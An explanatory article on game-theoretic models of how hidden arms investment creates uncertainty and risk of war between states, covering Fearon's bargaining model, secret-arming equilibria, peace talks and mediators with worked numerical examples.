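# Hidden arms investment as a source of uncertainty between states

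## Why states fight when both would gain from a settlement

Hidden arms investment is military spending that a rival state cannot observe when it bargains or decides whether to attack. The spending may go to a weapons programme, a stockpile or a line of research. Since 2008 political scientists have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other parties decide, to model how such concealment can itself lead to war. Their models extend an older theory, the bargaining model of war, which treats war as a breakdown in negotiation.

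That theory took its standard form when Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders fight at all. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of land or influence the war would produce. Fearon knew that some leaders are irrational and that others start wars whose harm falls on their citizens, but he set both cases aside to see whether any reason for war would remain.

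### The bargaining range

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes everything. The weaker state would win with probability 0.3, and war would cost each side 0.1. On average, war is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the weaker state and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the stronger. The weaker state therefore prefers any share above 0.2 to fighting. The stronger prefers any deal that leaves it more than 0.6, and so gives its rival less than 0.4. Both states do better by settling than by fighting if the weaker state's share is between 0.2 and 0.4.

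The bargaining range is the set of peaceful divisions that both states prefer to fighting. If the weaker state wins with probability *p*, its share in these divisions runs from *p* minus its own cost of war to *p* plus its rival's cost. The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

The range of settlements that both states prefer to war exists even when one state has good reason to threaten war. Say the weaker state holds only 0.1 of the prize today. Fighting is worth 0.2 to that state, so it can credibly demand more. But the stronger state would rather give up another 0.1 or 0.2 than fight. So the weaker state's small share explains why it demands more, but not why the two states would go to war.

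Fearon's result rests on three assumptions: there is one true probability that each side would win, leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and the prize is divisible. The last looks the most doubtful, since some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be shared. Fearon replied that states can add money or concessions on other issues, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, or can settle the matter by lot. Drawing lots with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 would give our two states the same chances as a war, without the losses of fighting. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that deals both sides prefer to war exist even over an indivisible prize, and that the obstacle is the lack of anything to hold the loser to the result.

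Fearon concluded that only two mechanisms convincingly explain war between rational states. One is that a state has private information about its own strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. The other is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself not to exploit an advantage later. The review article *Information, Uncertainty, and War* (2017) still treats uncertainty and commitment as the two major causes of costly conflict in the bargaining model.

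### Private information and the incentive to lie

If each of our two states were certain of victory, each would value war at 0.9, and no division of a prize worth 1 could satisfy both. Historians have often explained wars by this kind of mutual optimism. Fearon objects that rational people with the same evidence should reach the same estimate. Two rational governments can therefore disagree about the odds only if at least one knows something the other does not.

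Private information alone does not explain why states fight, because they could share it. Sharing it would bring their estimates together and show them the deals that both prefer to war. But a government that wants a good deal as well as peace has reason to exaggerate its strength to win concessions, and to hide its strength when disclosure would help the enemy prepare.

Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost sure that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence service, and its leaders knew far more than the Russians did about how a decade of reform had improved their army. They were willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar, confident of his position, made no real concessions. Japan could not simply correct him,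 because Russian leaders had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. The case fits the argument well, but Fearon called the link between concealed capabilities and disagreement over strength plausible and admitted that nobody had yet worked out the theory.

### The final offer

To work out how much risk a sensible government would run when it cannot see what its rival knows, suppose that war still costs each state 0.1. The stronger state makes one final offer, which its rival can accept or answer with war. The stronger state now does not know whether its rival would win with probability 0.3 or 0.5, and it thinks the second case has a probability of 0.25. The weaker kind of rival accepts 0.2 or more. War is worth 0.4 to the tougher kind, so it accepts nothing less.

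| Offer to the rival | If the rival's chance of winning is 0.3 | If it is 0.5 | Average for the stronger state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | accepts; stronger state keeps 0.6 | accepts; stronger state keeps 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | accepts; stronger state keeps 0.8 | refuses; war is worth 0.4 to the stronger state | 0.7 |

The stronger state offers 0.2 and accepts a one-in-four chance of war, because on average this leaves it better off than a generous offer that guarantees peace. If war follows, it happens even though a split that both states preferred was available. The low offer remains better as long as the probability of the tougher rival is below one half. Doubling each side's cost of war lowers that threshold to one third, because a refusal then does the stronger state more harm.

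In Fearon's own version, both states agree about the odds of victory, but one does not know the other's cost of war. Suppose both know that the rival's chance of winning is 0.3, and its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. If the stronger state offers 0.3 − *y*, the rival refuses whenever its cost is below *y*, which happens with probability *y*/0.2. The stronger state could keep 0.7 for certain. It gets *y* more than that if the rival accepts, but only 0.6, its value for war, if the rival refuses. Its best choice is *y* = 0.05, an offer of 0.25, and the chance of war is again one in four. If the stronger state's own cost of war falls from 0.1 to 0.02, it offers 0.21 and the chance of war rises to 45 per cent. Fearon proved more generally that when the proposer's own cost is low enough, its best offer always carries some risk of war. Uncertainty about the other side's willingness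 to fight can therefore lead to war even when both states agree about who is stronger.

These results depend partly on the rule that there is only one offer. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008), in *Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, analysed a model in which states can make another offer without fighting first, and may reach agreement after a delay. Real crises usually leave time for a second proposal, so the single offer probably makes war look harder to avoid than it is. The theory is also limited in how well it can explain particular wars. In the example above, the same government with the same beliefs makes the same offer and gets peace three times out of four. According to *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon's article, his conditions are therefore necessary for war but not sufficient, and explaining why one particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

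### Equilibrium, beliefs and mixed strategies

In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each party, such that no party could do better by changing only its own plan. In the example with the table, the stronger state plans to offer 0.2, and the rival plans to accept any offer worth at least as much to it as war. Neither would gain by changing its plan, so the plans form an equilibrium in which war sometimes happens.

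Equilibrium also determines what states can learn from each other's behaviour. Suppose that the rival stages a large military exercise before the offer. A tough rival would do this 80 per cent of the time, and a weak one 20 per cent. Out of 100 rivals, 25 are tough and 75 weak, so 20 tough ones and 15 weak ones hold exercises. After seeing an exercise, the stronger state should raise its estimate that the rival is tough from 25 per cent to 20 in 35, or about 57 per cent. This calculation follows Bayes's rule for updating beliefs on evidence. Because the new estimate is above one half, the stronger state now offers 0.4.

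A weak rival can anticipate this. If exercises cost nothing, it will always hold one and gain an extra 0.2. Tough states can do no more than hold one too, so an exercise does not show whether a state is weak or tough. Fearon proved a version of this for diplomatic statements. When a state loses nothing by making a statement and the listener's response is not random, the listener makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war does not change.

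German leaders discounted Russian warnings in July 1914. Secretary of State Jagow had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" when the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but a bluffing government would have said the same thing. A signal is informative only if a weaker or less determined state would be unwilling to send it. Mobilising troops can be such a signal, but it also makes war more likely.

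A state's inferences about its opponent can also keep it from starting a war. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, model two countries and a new weapon. Each country is equally likely to be able to attack with the weapon, only to defend against it, or to do neither, and either can start a war or leave an equal split in place. In equilibrium, only countries that can attack with the weapon start wars. A country that can only defend wins 17 times in 30 against an average opponent, so if the cost of war is low enough, fighting seems better than keeping half the prize. But its decision matters only if its opponent has not started a war, which implies that the opponent cannot attack with the weapon. Against the other two types, the defender wins exactly half the time, so the cost of fighting makes war worse than the equal split.

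It is less certain whether real governments reason this way about strength. Fearon wrote in 1995 that he knew of no clear case in which leaders facing a stubborn opponent in a crisis concluded that they were less likely to win than they had thought. Leaders do often revise their view of an opponent's resolve.

Some games have no equilibrium in which every party's action is predictable. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) gives the example of two states that hold 5 and 4 units of arms. An attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's arms to win, and each state decides whether to build one more unit without seeing the other's decision.

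If the state with 4 units does not build, the leader can go to 6 and conquer it. Expecting that, the smaller state builds. But if the smaller state is going to build, the leader's extra unit would be wasted, so the leader does not build. The smaller state then has no need to build, but if it doesn't, the leader can again go to 6 and conquer it.

With any pair of fixed choices, at least one state would gain by switching. The states can reach equilibrium only with mixed strategies, in which each chooses between actions with set probabilities, so that its rival cannot predict the choice. Each state's probabilities leave the other with nothing to gain by favouring one action over another. When arms are cheap, the smaller state almost always builds and the leader almost never does, but neither can be certain of the other's choice.

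### The commitment problem

Rational states can also fight when neither has secrets. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers a quiet life to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone.

Surprise attack can put states in the same position. Suppose that, in the earlier example with a prize worth 1, the weaker state would win with probability 0.45 if it struck first and 0.15 if its rival did. To give up the chance of surprise, it must receive at least 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. The stronger state is also tempted to strike first, so it will let the weaker state have at most 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25. Both states would still prefer some splits to war, but under any split at least one of them would do better by attacking first. Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first is often large enough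 to remove every workable deal. He thought it more likely to narrow the range of deals and make other causes of war more dangerous.

Concessions can raise the same difficulty. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One of its main reasons was the fear that he would use them to press for more. Both governments had wanted to avoid the war that followed. Preventive war, an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger, arises from the same inability to promise restraint. Powell found that all these cases involve a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power.

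Powell also thought that scholars had relied too heavily on private information. In the usual models, states that know everything about each other always settle, so learning more should make peace more likely. But in the 1930s Britain learned more about Hitler and moved towards war. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders grew more confident that they faced an opponent they would rather fight than satisfy. Long civil wars are also hard for the theory to explain, since after a few years the two sides usually know each other's strength quite well. These are good objections to private information as a complete theory of war, but they are much weaker objections to it as an account of how wars begin.

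### The origin of the secrets

In the proof behind Fearon's final offer, chance (which game theorists call "Nature") first picks one state's cost of war and reveals it only to that state. This private information is the only part of the model that does not result from someone's decision. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) observe in *Learning When to Fight* that the canonical theories typically treat differences in information as given from outside, although these differences often result from states' deliberate decisions.

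A model can reasonably treat some secrets as random draws, such as how many casualties a country's people will bear, because no government chooses them. But governments do choose their military strength when they decide how many missiles to buy and which laboratories to fund. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities from imperfect observation of its actions, and remark that theories of conflict have paid less attention to the latter. Hidden investment involves both, since an action that rivals can't observe produces a capability they don't know. In the models in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008), states that start with no secrets create them by arming.

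It is not obvious why states should succeed in keeping their arms purchases secret. A rival that knows a government's interests, its budget and the price of weapons could work out what that government will buy without seeing any of it. If states choose how strong to be, it is therefore unclear where uncertainty about their strength comes from.

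## How secret arming creates the uncertainty that leads to war

Meirowitz and Sartori argue that states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their strength, even though this sometimes ends in war. If a rival expects a state to arm, it will make concessions, which the state can accept without buying any arms. If the rival expects the state not to arm, it will concede little, and the state does better to arm in secret. Often, then, no level of arming remains the state's best choice once the rival expects it, so the rival cannot predict what the state will buy. Meirowitz and Sartori use this argument to explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and often disagree about who is stronger.

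### From hidden arms to the risk of war

In some models of secret arming, two states start with no private information, so each knows the other's resources, aims and costs. Each invests in military capacity without seeing what the other has invested. They then bargain, and if they fail to agree, they fight a war whose payoffs depend on the arms of both.

Hidden arms help a state only if there is a war, because a rival that cannot see them will not improve its offer in response. A state that was sure of peace would therefore spend the money on something else, and its rival would never know. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) concludes that if arming is hidden, no reasonable model of conflict has an equilibrium in which states arm and never fight.

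In a January 2016 draft of the same article, Meirowitz and colleagues argued that the states could not live in peace without arms, because each would want to arm secretly and subjugate the other. This half of the argument holds only if arms are cheap enough and war is not too destructive. A state has no reason to arm against an unarmed neighbour if it would lose more from fighting than it could win.

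Meirowitz and Ramsay report in *Investing in Failure* that, under the 2008 result, there is a risk of war in equilibrium if and only if the states randomise their investments. They also report that Meirowitz and Sartori found a strong condition that is necessary and sufficient for an equilibrium without war. The result covers many kinds of bargaining, whereas Meirowitz and Sartori's 2006 working paper, *Secrecy and War*, presented a single model. As Meirowitz and Ramsay point out, however, the 2008 article establishes only whether states can avoid war. A specific case is more useful for describing closely how they behave when they cannot.

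### A worked example

The following example is not from any of these papers, and its numbers are chosen only to keep the arithmetic short. Two states again dispute a prize worth 1, and war costs each of them 0.1. The arming state would win a war with probability 0.3, or 0.6 if it secretly spends 0.1 on arms. The watching state makes one final offer without being able to see whether its rival has armed.

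War is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the arming state if it has not armed, and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 if it has. The watching state can therefore sensibly offer either 0.5, which its rival will accept in either case, or 0.2, which only an unarmed rival will accept. The table shows what each state ends up with after the costs of arms and war.

| | Watching state offers 0.5 | Watching state offers 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
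| Arming state arms | settlement: arming state 0.4, watching state 0.5 | war: arming state 0.4, watching state 0.3 |
| Arming state does not arm | settlement: arming state 0.5, watching state 0.5 | settlement: arming state 0.2, watching state 0.8 |

If the arming state always armed, the watching state would know it had weapons without seeing them. It would offer 0.5, because war against an armed rival would leave it only 0.3. But the arming state could then skip the purchase, still accept the 0.5 and save 0.1.

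If the arming state never armed, the watching state would offer 0.2. The arming state could then arm in secret, refuse the offer and fight. This would give it 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average, twice the offer. So neither always arming nor never arming is stable.

The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. Let *q* be the probability that the arming state arms. The generous offer always leaves the watching state with 0.5. The low offer leaves it with 0.8 if its rival is unarmed and 0.3 if its rival is armed, or 0.8 − 0.5*q* on average. The two offers are equally good for the watching state when *q* = 0.6. If the arming state armed less often, the watching state would always make the low offer, and arming would then be the better choice. If it armed more often, the watching state would always make the generous offer, and staying unarmed would be better.

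Let *r* be the probability that the watching state makes the generous offer. An armed state gets 0.4 whichever offer it receives. An unarmed state gets 0.5 from the generous offer and 0.2 from the low one, for an average of 0.2 + 0.3*r*. These payoffs are equal when *r* = 2/3. War happens when an armed state receives the low offer, which has a probability of 0.6 × 1/3, or 20 per cent.

When it makes its offer, the watching state doesn't know which of two rivals it faces, like the stronger state in the earlier final-offer example. That example assumed the chance of a tough rival, but here the probability of 0.6 follows from the costs of arms and war, which both states know. This is endogenous uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that results from the states' own choices. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) finds a similar pattern in a model of preventive war. Under some conditions, the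 arming state invests with a set probability, and a watching state that has seen no sign of investment randomises between making an offer and declaring war.

### Visible arms waste just as much

If the watching state could see its rival's arms, it would offer 0.5 to an armed rival and 0.2 to an unarmed one. Arming would raise the offer by 0.3 at a cost of 0.1, so the rival would always arm. The watching state would always offer enough to avoid war.

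| | Hidden arms | Visible arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the state arms | 60% | 100% |
| Probability of war | 20% | 0 |
| Average spending on arms | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Average losses from war, both sides | 0.04 | 0 |
| Total waste | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The totals match because each state does equally well in both cases. An armed state receives 0.5 whether it settles or fights, which leaves it 0.4 after paying for its arms. The watching state can always secure 0.5 with the generous offer, and with hidden arms the low offer does no better on average. Together they have 0.9 of a prize worth 1, a loss equal to the price of the arms. Secrecy replaces some of the spending on arms with an equal amount of war damage. This comparison counts money and war damage in the same units, but most citizens would not be indifferent between a tax for weapons and a one-in-five chance of war.

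An armed state gains nothing by proving that it has armed, because the watching state would then offer 0.5, exactly what the armed state expects to get from war. Whenever proof prevented a war, it would save the two states 0.2 in war costs, but the watching state would keep the whole saving because it makes the offer. If showing the weapons also helped the watching state counter them, and so cut the armed state's chance of victory from 0.6 to 0.55, the armed state would be worse off by 0.05.

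Secrecy is much harder to sustain if the armed state receives part of the benefits of peace. If the watching state had to give 0.55 to a rival with proven arms, every armed state would reveal its arms, and the watching state would take silence to mean weakness. The arming state would always arm and show it, so the outcome would be the same as with visible arms, except that the arming state would get a better deal. Concealment in the example therefore depends on the watching state's power to make a final offer that leaves its rival with no share of the benefits of peace.

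The watching state would like to give up some of that power. If it could commit in advance to offering 0.41, its rival would have no reason to arm, since arming and fighting brings only 0.4. There would be no arms and no war, and the watching state would keep 0.59 rather than 0.5. But once it was confident that its rival had not armed, it would want to offer only 0.2, and the rival would expect this. The war in the example therefore involves both of the causes Fearon identified. The watching state fights because it does not know its rival's strength, and the rival armed because the watching state could not commit to a fair offer.

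### How much depends on the assumptions

Meirowitz and Sartori assume that states start out without secrets, to isolate the effect of arming and show that it can create dangerous uncertainty on its own. Real states always start out with some secrets, including ones they did not choose, so the argument shows that hidden arming is a possible source of the uncertainty behind a given war, but not how much of that uncertainty it accounts for.

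Rivals always know something about each other's strength. Meirowitz and colleagues hold that their results survive this, as long as some information remains private. The same is true in the example. Suppose the watching state can see investments that raise its rival's chance of winning to 0.5, and only the last step, from 0.5 to 0.6, is secret and costs a third as much as before. The arming state then takes the secret step with probability 1/3, so better observation reduces the chance of war from 20 to 11 per cent. Spies who might discover an investment complicate the calculation further.

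In the example, only one state arms. Meirowitz and colleagues let both states arm secretly and then make simultaneous demands, with war if the demands add up to more than the prize. Suppose war reduces a prize worth 1 to 0.8, an armed state beats an unarmed one 80 per cent of the time, and arming costs 0.09. In the best equilibrium that they identify, each state arms with probability one half, and war breaks out only when both have armed, which happens a quarter of the time. In another equilibrium, both states arm because they expect to fight, and then they do. If arming costs less than about 0.08, the states cannot improve on this outcome.

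The outcome also depends on who makes the final demand. Suppose the arming state made it in the example. If unarmed, it could ask for 0.4, the most that the watching state would give up to avoid war with it. Secretly arming and fighting would also bring 0.4, so the state would gain nothing by arming, and peace without arms would just be possible. If arms cost slightly less than 0.1, the state would again gain by arming secretly. A state is less likely to arm in secret when it already does well from peace.

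A state has no incentive to arm if war would be very destructive. If war cost it more than 0.5, it would value fighting at less than 0.1 even when armed, which is less than the cost of the arms. It would not arm, and it would accept whatever it was offered. There would also be no war if the state needed the same weapons against a third country and the watching state knew this. The watching state would then expect it to arm and would make the generous offer. The argument applies best to investment that is worthwhile only if there is a war with this particular rival.

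The models make different predictions about what happens when arms become more expensive. If sanctions double the cost of arming to 0.2 in the example, the arming state still arms 60 per cent of the time, because that figure depends on the watching state's payoffs. But the watching state now makes the generous offer only a third of the time, and the chance of war doubles to 40 per cent. The state stops arming, and the risk of war disappears, only when arming costs more than 0.3.

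Meirowitz and Ramsay explain why this can happen. Hidden arms benefit a state only in a war, so a state that randomises must expect war to be just likely enough to justify the cost of a little more investment. They prove that when a state's arms are equally useful whatever its rival has, the probability of war at a given level of investment equals the cost of a little more investment divided by what it would add to the payoff from war. The same rule applies to the single step in the example, where the cost of 0.1 divided by the gain of 0.3 gives an armed state's one-third chance of war.

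But in the model of Meirowitz and colleagues, where both states can arm, a higher cost of arming can reduce the risk of war. In the numerical case above, raising the cost from 0.085 to 0.09 lowers the probability that each state arms from 0.55 to 0.5, and the chance of war from 30 to 25 per cent. Hidden arming creates a risk of war in both models, so that conclusion is fairly robust. Drawing conclusions about sanctions from either model would be unwise.

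### Governments do not roll dice

Meirowitz and colleagues acknowledge that states do not literally decide at random whether to fund a missile. They offer two other ways to understand a theory in which states arm with probability 0.6.

The game theorist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that small private differences between players can produce the same behaviour as randomising. Suppose that arming costs between 0.09 and 0.11, with every figure equally likely, and that only the arming state knows the exact cost. It arms if the cost is below 0.102 and otherwise does not, so its decision is not random. The watching state knows this rule but not the cost, so it still puts the probability of arming at 0.6. It makes the generous offer 66 per cent of the time, and the chance of war is still about 20 per cent. If the arming state were also slightly uncertain about the watching state's cost of war, the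 watching state would not need to randomise either.

This reply brings back a little private information at the start, which the theory was meant to do without. The watching state is unsure about the price of a weapon by at most 0.02, and as a result it does not know whether its rival has a 30 or 60 per cent chance of winning. The reply also makes the theory more realistic, because in equilibrium a government finds arming and restraint almost equally attractive. Minor considerations, such as a budget dispute or one minister's opinion, can then decide which it chooses, and foreign intelligence services are least likely to know about these.

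Meirowitz and colleagues also interpret the probability as a measure of how much a state invests in uncertain technology. A state might spend 0.06 on a programme with a 60 per cent chance of producing a better weapon, then keep the result secret. They add that in their model it would then make no difference whether rivals could see the spending, but in the example above it does. If the watching state sees a programme with a 61 per cent chance of success, its best choice is always the generous offer. The arming state then has no reason to spend more or less, and there is no war, although nobody outside knows whether the programme worked. So randomness in research is a good substitute for randomised decisions only where the spending is also hidden.

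Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, also appeal to decision processes that rivals cannot see. They suggest imagining many countries whose policies are fixed but differ. A state that does not know which kind of country it will face then reasons as if its rival were choosing its policy at random. This interpretation fits a state meeting an unfamiliar opponent better than it fits two old enemies who have studied each other for decades.

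### When rivals can see each other's arms

Jackson and Morelli's own model shows that states may randomise their arms, and fight, without any secrecy. In each period two countries choose their arms at the same time, see each other's forces, and then decide whether to attack. In the basic version they cannot make binding agreements. If war is extremely costly, they can live in peace without arms. If it costs very little, they may fight at once to save the future cost of arming. In between, war and peace are both possible in every period. In one example, where the victor captures half of the loser's future income and both countries value the next period half as much as the present one, this middle range covers wars that cost each side between an eighth and a half of its income for one period.

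Peace cannot last in the middle range because no fixed level of arms is stable. If both countries had large, equal forces, either could cut its spending slightly without being attacked, since war is costly. But if forces became small, a country could gain by arming heavily and attacking. So countries vary their arms, and Jackson and Morelli prove that, when the two are alike, three kinds of force must appear. "Doves" never attack but are sometimes attacked, while "hawks" sometimes attack and are too strong for anyone to attack. "Deterrents" are medium-sized forces that would not be worth buying against weaker rivals but discourage some of the attacks that weaker forces would suffer. Without deterrents, hawks would gain so much that no country would remain a dove.

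When a hawk attacks a dove in this model, both know who is stronger. They fight because they cannot make a deal that will hold, not because they are uncertain about each other's strength. In the example with visible arms, the states always reach such a deal. Jackson and Morelli themselves draw the contrast with Meirowitz and Sartori. A country that expected peace could cut all its military spending without anyone knowing if arms were hidden, but when arms are visible it can cut them only as far as its rival will tolerate.

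An extension of the model adds a chance that countries can reach a binding settlement after seeing each other's arms. As this chance increases, up to a threshold, war becomes less common overall, but more countries become hawks. A hawk gains nothing from a settlement, because the payment only matches what it would have gained from war. Doves do gain, so being a dove would be the best choice unless doves also met hawks more often. Fewer countries choose deterrent forces, and war is more likely than before when no settlement is available. Total welfare does not change because, as in the example, higher spending on arms cancels the benefit of fewer wars.

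Fearon's 2011 arming model has visible arms too, but they accumulate from one period to the next. A state can hide only its current decision to build, and its rival sees the result before either decides whether to attack. If two identical states are patient enough and arms are cheap enough, they build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other adds none. If an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's arms to win, they stop at three units each, because four against three is not enough. If an attacker needs three times as many, they stop at one. Equal states build larger arsenals when they are worse at noticing each other's build-ups, but they do not fight.

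War becomes possible when the states differ, for example when one wants territory and the other wants only safety. The state that wants safety will build an army if it expects an attack. The expansionist state will not build one if it expects its rival to, because it does not want to pay for an army it will never use. As in the example of secret arming, neither can settle on a predictable choice, and the expansionist state attacks if it has built an army and the other has not.

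Fearon's results suggest that war would not be very likely even then. Suppose again that two states have 5 and 4 units, and that the leader can conquer its rival only by building while the rival does not. A unit costs a fifth of a state's income per period, conquest would raise the victor's income by half, and both states value the next period at 90 per cent of the present one. By Fearon's formulas, the leader builds about once in 440 periods and the smaller state builds 96 per cent of the time, so the chance that the leader can attack in any one period is about 1 in 10,000. The smaller state would lose everything if it were caught unprepared, so even a slight threat makes it build. In the example with a 20 per cent chance of war, the watching state risked only a worse share of the prize, so it was willing to gamble much more often.

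## What follows when secrets are chosen: limits on beliefs, mediators and private learning

Most models of crisis bargaining begin with an assumed belief, such as a one-in-four chance that the rival is tough. If the rival chose its own strength, a theorist can't pick that number freely, because it has to match what a sensible rival would do. Anyone who designs a way to settle disputes has a similar problem, because states that expect a certain kind of help in a crisis may arm differently beforehand.

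### Which beliefs can be right

Meirowitz and Ramsay illustrate the first point with two countries and an institution that proposes an equal split of a prize worth 1. If either country refuses, they fight. Each country is either strong or weak. Suppose, for illustration, that war between a strong country and a weak one gives the strong one 0.7 and the weak one 0.2, war between two weak countries gives each 0.4, and war between two strong ones gives each 0.3. Weak countries accept the split and strong ones refuse it. A country's answer matters only if the other has accepted, which implies that the other is weak. Only a strong country does better by fighting a weak one than by accepting the split.

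Suppose that each of two countries decides in secret whether to become strong, at a cost of 0.17. If rivals were strong half the time, becoming strong would raise a country's average payoff by only 0.15, so neither country would do so. The gain reaches 0.17 when rivals are strong 30 per cent of the time. If the two countries behave alike, this is the only belief that fits their choices, and it implies a 51 per cent chance of war. If the cost were 0.12, the belief would have to be 80 per cent and the chance of war 96 per cent. A conventional model might assume that each country is strong with probability one half, which implies a 75 per cent chance of war. That assumption is right only if the cost is exactly 0.15.

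The same reasoning applies when a state can choose among many levels of arms. At every level it might choose, the risk of war must be just high enough to justify the cost of slightly more arms. Each level therefore puts a separate condition on the rival's probabilities, and a single set of probabilities must meet them all. Meirowitz and Ramsay prove that if beliefs are spread smoothly over a range and the chance of war is never 0 or 1, a tiny change in how that chance depends on arms can leave no smooth set of beliefs that meets every condition. In *Investment and Bargaining* (2010), they also show that a uniform belief, with every value in a range equally likely, cannot result from investment in one standard model of trade, whatever the investment costs.

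These results constrain theorists more than governments, and they apply only to secrets that a state chose. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a belief can meet them even if no investment would produce it. In practice, they are useful for checking estimates. If an intelligence service thinks it equally likely that a rival has or has not built a secret weapon, the weapon's cost and its value in war should make the rival roughly indifferent about building it. Otherwise, the service has misjudged the probability or the rival's interests.

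### Peace talks can reward arming

Peace talks normally begin after the parties have armed. Meirowitz and colleagues show that judging talks by how many of the resulting disputes they settle can be misleading. In the numerical case given earlier, both states can arm in secret, war shrinks a prize of 1 to 0.8, an armed state beats an unarmed one 80 per cent of the time, and arming costs 0.09. Without talks, each state arms half the time, and war follows when both have armed.

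In this equilibrium, an armed state gets 0.64 from an unarmed rival, which accepts 0.36. Two unarmed states get 0.5 each, and two armed states fight and get an average of 0.4 each. Arming therefore gains a state 0.14 against an unarmed rival and 0.04 against an armed rival it fights. If two armed states could agree on an equal split, the gain would be 0.14 there too, so war reduces the gain by 0.1. Since arming costs 0.09, it is worthwhile as long as an armed state expects to fight less than half the time.

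Suppose the states meet after arming, tell each other whether they are armed, and look for a settlement. An unarmed state tells the truth because, if it claimed to be armed, it might end up at war with a rival that was. If the talks settled one in ten disputes between two armed states, and states armed as often as before, the chance of war would fall from 25 to 22.5 per cent. But an armed state would then fight only 45 per cent of the time, and arming would be worth more than it cost. States would therefore arm more often, until an armed state again expected to fight half the time. This happens when each arms with probability 5/9, which raises the chance of war to 5/9 × 1/2, or about 28 per cent.

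Meirowitz and colleagues prove that whenever direct talks make peace more likely at each level of arming, they also lead to more arming, more war overall and lower welfare. The proof covers cases in which arming is neither very cheap nor very expensive.

The result also depends on two armed states sometimes fighting after each has admitted to being armed, although both would prefer to split the prize. Meirowitz and colleagues treat this as a failure to coordinate, which can happen when extremists disrupt a negotiation. Their example is Yitzhak Rabin's assassination in 1995, during the Oslo peace process. The talks work only if there is some risk of failure, because if two states that claimed to be armed always got an equal split, unarmed states would make the same claim.

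### What a mediator can do

A mediator with no money, troops or secret information can do better than direct talks. It hears from each state privately, then either proposes a division or withdraws. The table compares the three arrangements in the example.

| | No talks | Direct talks | Mediator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that each state arms | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Probability of war | 25% | 28% | 17% |
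| Each state's average payoff | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The mediator's advantage is that it need not pass on everything it hears. In direct talks, an unarmed state that admits its weakness to an armed one gets at most 0.36. The best mediator usually proposes the same division, but about 9 per cent of the time it proposes an equal split. It also proposes an equal split to two armed states 16 per cent of the time. An armed state that receives this proposal doesn't know whether its rival is armed, and the mediator sets the probabilities so that the state is just willing to accept. An armed state therefore gets no more on average than it would by fighting, while an unarmed state does better than in direct talks, which reduces the reward for arming.

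The mediator arrives after the states have armed, so it aims only to settle the present dispute. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that it still achieves as much as a mediator whose task is also to discourage arming. The mediator tries to make it unattractive for a weak state to pretend to be strong, and this also makes it unattractive to become strong.

Such a mediator must be willing to quit. In the example, it quits 84 per cent of disputes between two armed states, and war follows. Meirowitz and colleagues interviewed an experienced mediator, Gianluca Esposito of the Council of Europe, who confirmed that a credible threat to quit is important. One interview is weak evidence that mediators would carry out the threat when they expect war to follow. The result still holds if there is a small chance that the mediator cannot quit, or that the parties resume talks on their own, but not if that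 chance is large. The mediator is also useful only when the secrets concern strength. If each state were hiding only its own cost of war, learning about its rival would not change what it could expect from fighting, so confidentiality would be useless.

Other kinds of outside help can also affect how much states arm. In *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) analyse a model in which only one state can arm in secret and the other makes a final offer, as in the worked example of secret arming. They find that an intervention that makes war less destructive for everyone leads to more arming and more war. In the worked example, halving each side's cost of war to 0.05 raises the probability of arming from 60 to 75 per cent and the chance of war from 20 to 25 per cent. The low offer becomes less risky for the watching state, so it is willing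 to make that offer even when its rival is more likely to be armed.

Aid that adds to the arming state's own efforts can have the opposite effect. If outside help gave the arming state a 0.7 chance of victory with the same weapons, instead of 0.6, the state would arm 67 per cent of the time. But the watching state would also make the generous offer more often, and the chance of war would fall to 17 per cent. Meirowitz and colleagues find that a commitment to this kind of aid generally favours peace.

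### Paying to learn one's own strength

States may also be unsure of their own strength, and can spend money to find out. Gibilisco and colleagues cite Russia's 1999 Zapad exercises, which were partly meant to help judge how aggressive Russian foreign policy should be. In their model, one state can secretly pay to learn its own strength. The other then makes a final offer without knowing whether its rival has learned anything. Unlike arming, learning doesn't make a state stronger, and it may reveal that the state is weak.

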